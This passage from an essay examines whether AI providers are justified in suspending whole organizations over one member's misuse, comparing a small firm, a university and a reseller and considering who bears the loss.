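This is a good answer to Lewis, who objected to spreading guilt, but a weaker one to Fletcher. If the other 99 employees aren't to blame, the provider is taking away their tool so that they will pressure someone else. Kant's followers would say the provider is using them merely as a means, an objection Fletcher mentions but does not rely on.

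Ordinary punishment also hurts innocent people, as Lewis pointed out, because a prisoner's family suffers. But that suffering is a side effect, since a court would jail a thief with no family just as readily. A sanction meant to encourage members to police each other works only if the offender's colleagues lose something. Using people this way is hard to justify unless they can do that policing.

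Members may also feel accused even if the provider doesn't blame them, as alpinisme did at first when the agricultural company lost access to Claude. A provider could avoid this by saying in its first email that it had suspended the whole organization and wasn't accusing each recipient.

### Three cases

The same arguments lead to different conclusions about a five-person firm whose owner uses a model to commit fraud, a university with one offender among 40,000 students, and a reseller that has ignored repeated warnings about its customers.

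| | Five-person firm | University | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the organization at fault? | Yes, because its owner runs it | Not unless it neglected its controls | Yes |
| Could the innocent people have stopped the misuse? | Probably not, because the offender is their boss | No | No, because the customers are strangers |
| Did they benefit from it? | Perhaps, through their wages | No | Perhaps, through lower prices |
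| Can the provider stop the misuse without cutting them off? | Only with difficulty | Usually, by blocking one student | Only if the reseller cooperates |

Cutting off the five-person firm is fair even though four innocent people may lose their access. If the provider blocked only the owner's login, the owner could borrow an employee's or order the staff to continue the work. But the four employees had little power over their boss, so the penalty should apply only to the firm. The provider would have no good reason to close their personal accounts or to treat their next employer with suspicion. If the bookkeeper knowingly prepared false invoices, the bookkeeper should answer for that separately.

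The university case is much easier to decide. The students have little in common beyond where they study, and none of them can monitor the other 39,999. If losing the model for a week costs each innocent student $20, a week's suspension would cost them about $800,000 in total. If the offender's misuse would do $500,000 of expected harm and blocking that student alone prevents 90% of it, suspending everyone else can prevent at most another $50,000.

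With the same assumptions, the suspension would be worth considering only if the expected harm were above $8 million. The expected harm from an attempt to make a biological weapon could easily exceed that. Even then, the provider should restore access as soon as it is confident it has found the right person, because the other students have done nothing to justify a longer wait.

A university that refused to help find the offender would be more at fault, but its students would be no more to blame. The provider could pressure the administration in other ways, for example by refusing to add new users or by ending the responsible department's special access.

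All the defences are much stronger for punishing the reseller than for punishing its honest customers, who may not even know whose account they are using. The reseller knew the rules, received warnings, could have removed the offenders and made money by keeping them. Cutting it off can still be right if there's no other way to stop the misuse, but the honest customers should then be able to get their money back from the reseller, because it put their service at risk.

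Fairness also requires providers to treat similar organizations alike. If a provider cuts off a small reseller after two warnings but gives a large one ten warnings, the small reseller has a legitimate complaint even if it deserved the cutoff.

### Who bears the loss

The people who lose most from a suspension are often those with less control. A manager may be able to approve buying another model that afternoon, but a junior employee has to wait for that approval and may still have to meet the same deadline. A freelancer paid by the document may earn less that week.

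When a provider suspends a university, students with money can buy their own subscriptions. Students who can't afford one, or who use the model to cope with a disability, lose more. A doctoral student with a thesis due on Friday also loses more than a first-year student on holiday.

Patients and clients are even further from the decision. If a clinic uses a model to translate for patients who don't speak the local language, a suspension could leave a patient unable to explain their symptoms. The patient never agreed to the provider's terms and can't supervise the clinic's staff. Levinson's argument about members' knowledge and control doesn't justify cutting off service to people like this. Only the need to prevent a more serious harm could justify it, and the clinic would still need time to find an interpreter.

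Some people can lose access even if no suspension takes place. An organization that fears a collective sanction may keep out people it considers risky, as British universities did when they stopped recruiting from Pakistan. Dillbary and Miceli warn that self-interest and bigotry often motivate those who impose collective sanctions, and the same motives could influence whom an organization excludes. A company might deny the model to its foreign contractors, or a university to chemistry students from certain countries.

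These exclusions would be especially hard to challenge. A suspended user gets a notice and can appeal to the provider, but a student whose university quietly withholds access because of their nationality may never learn the reason. The provider would see only that the university had fewer users.
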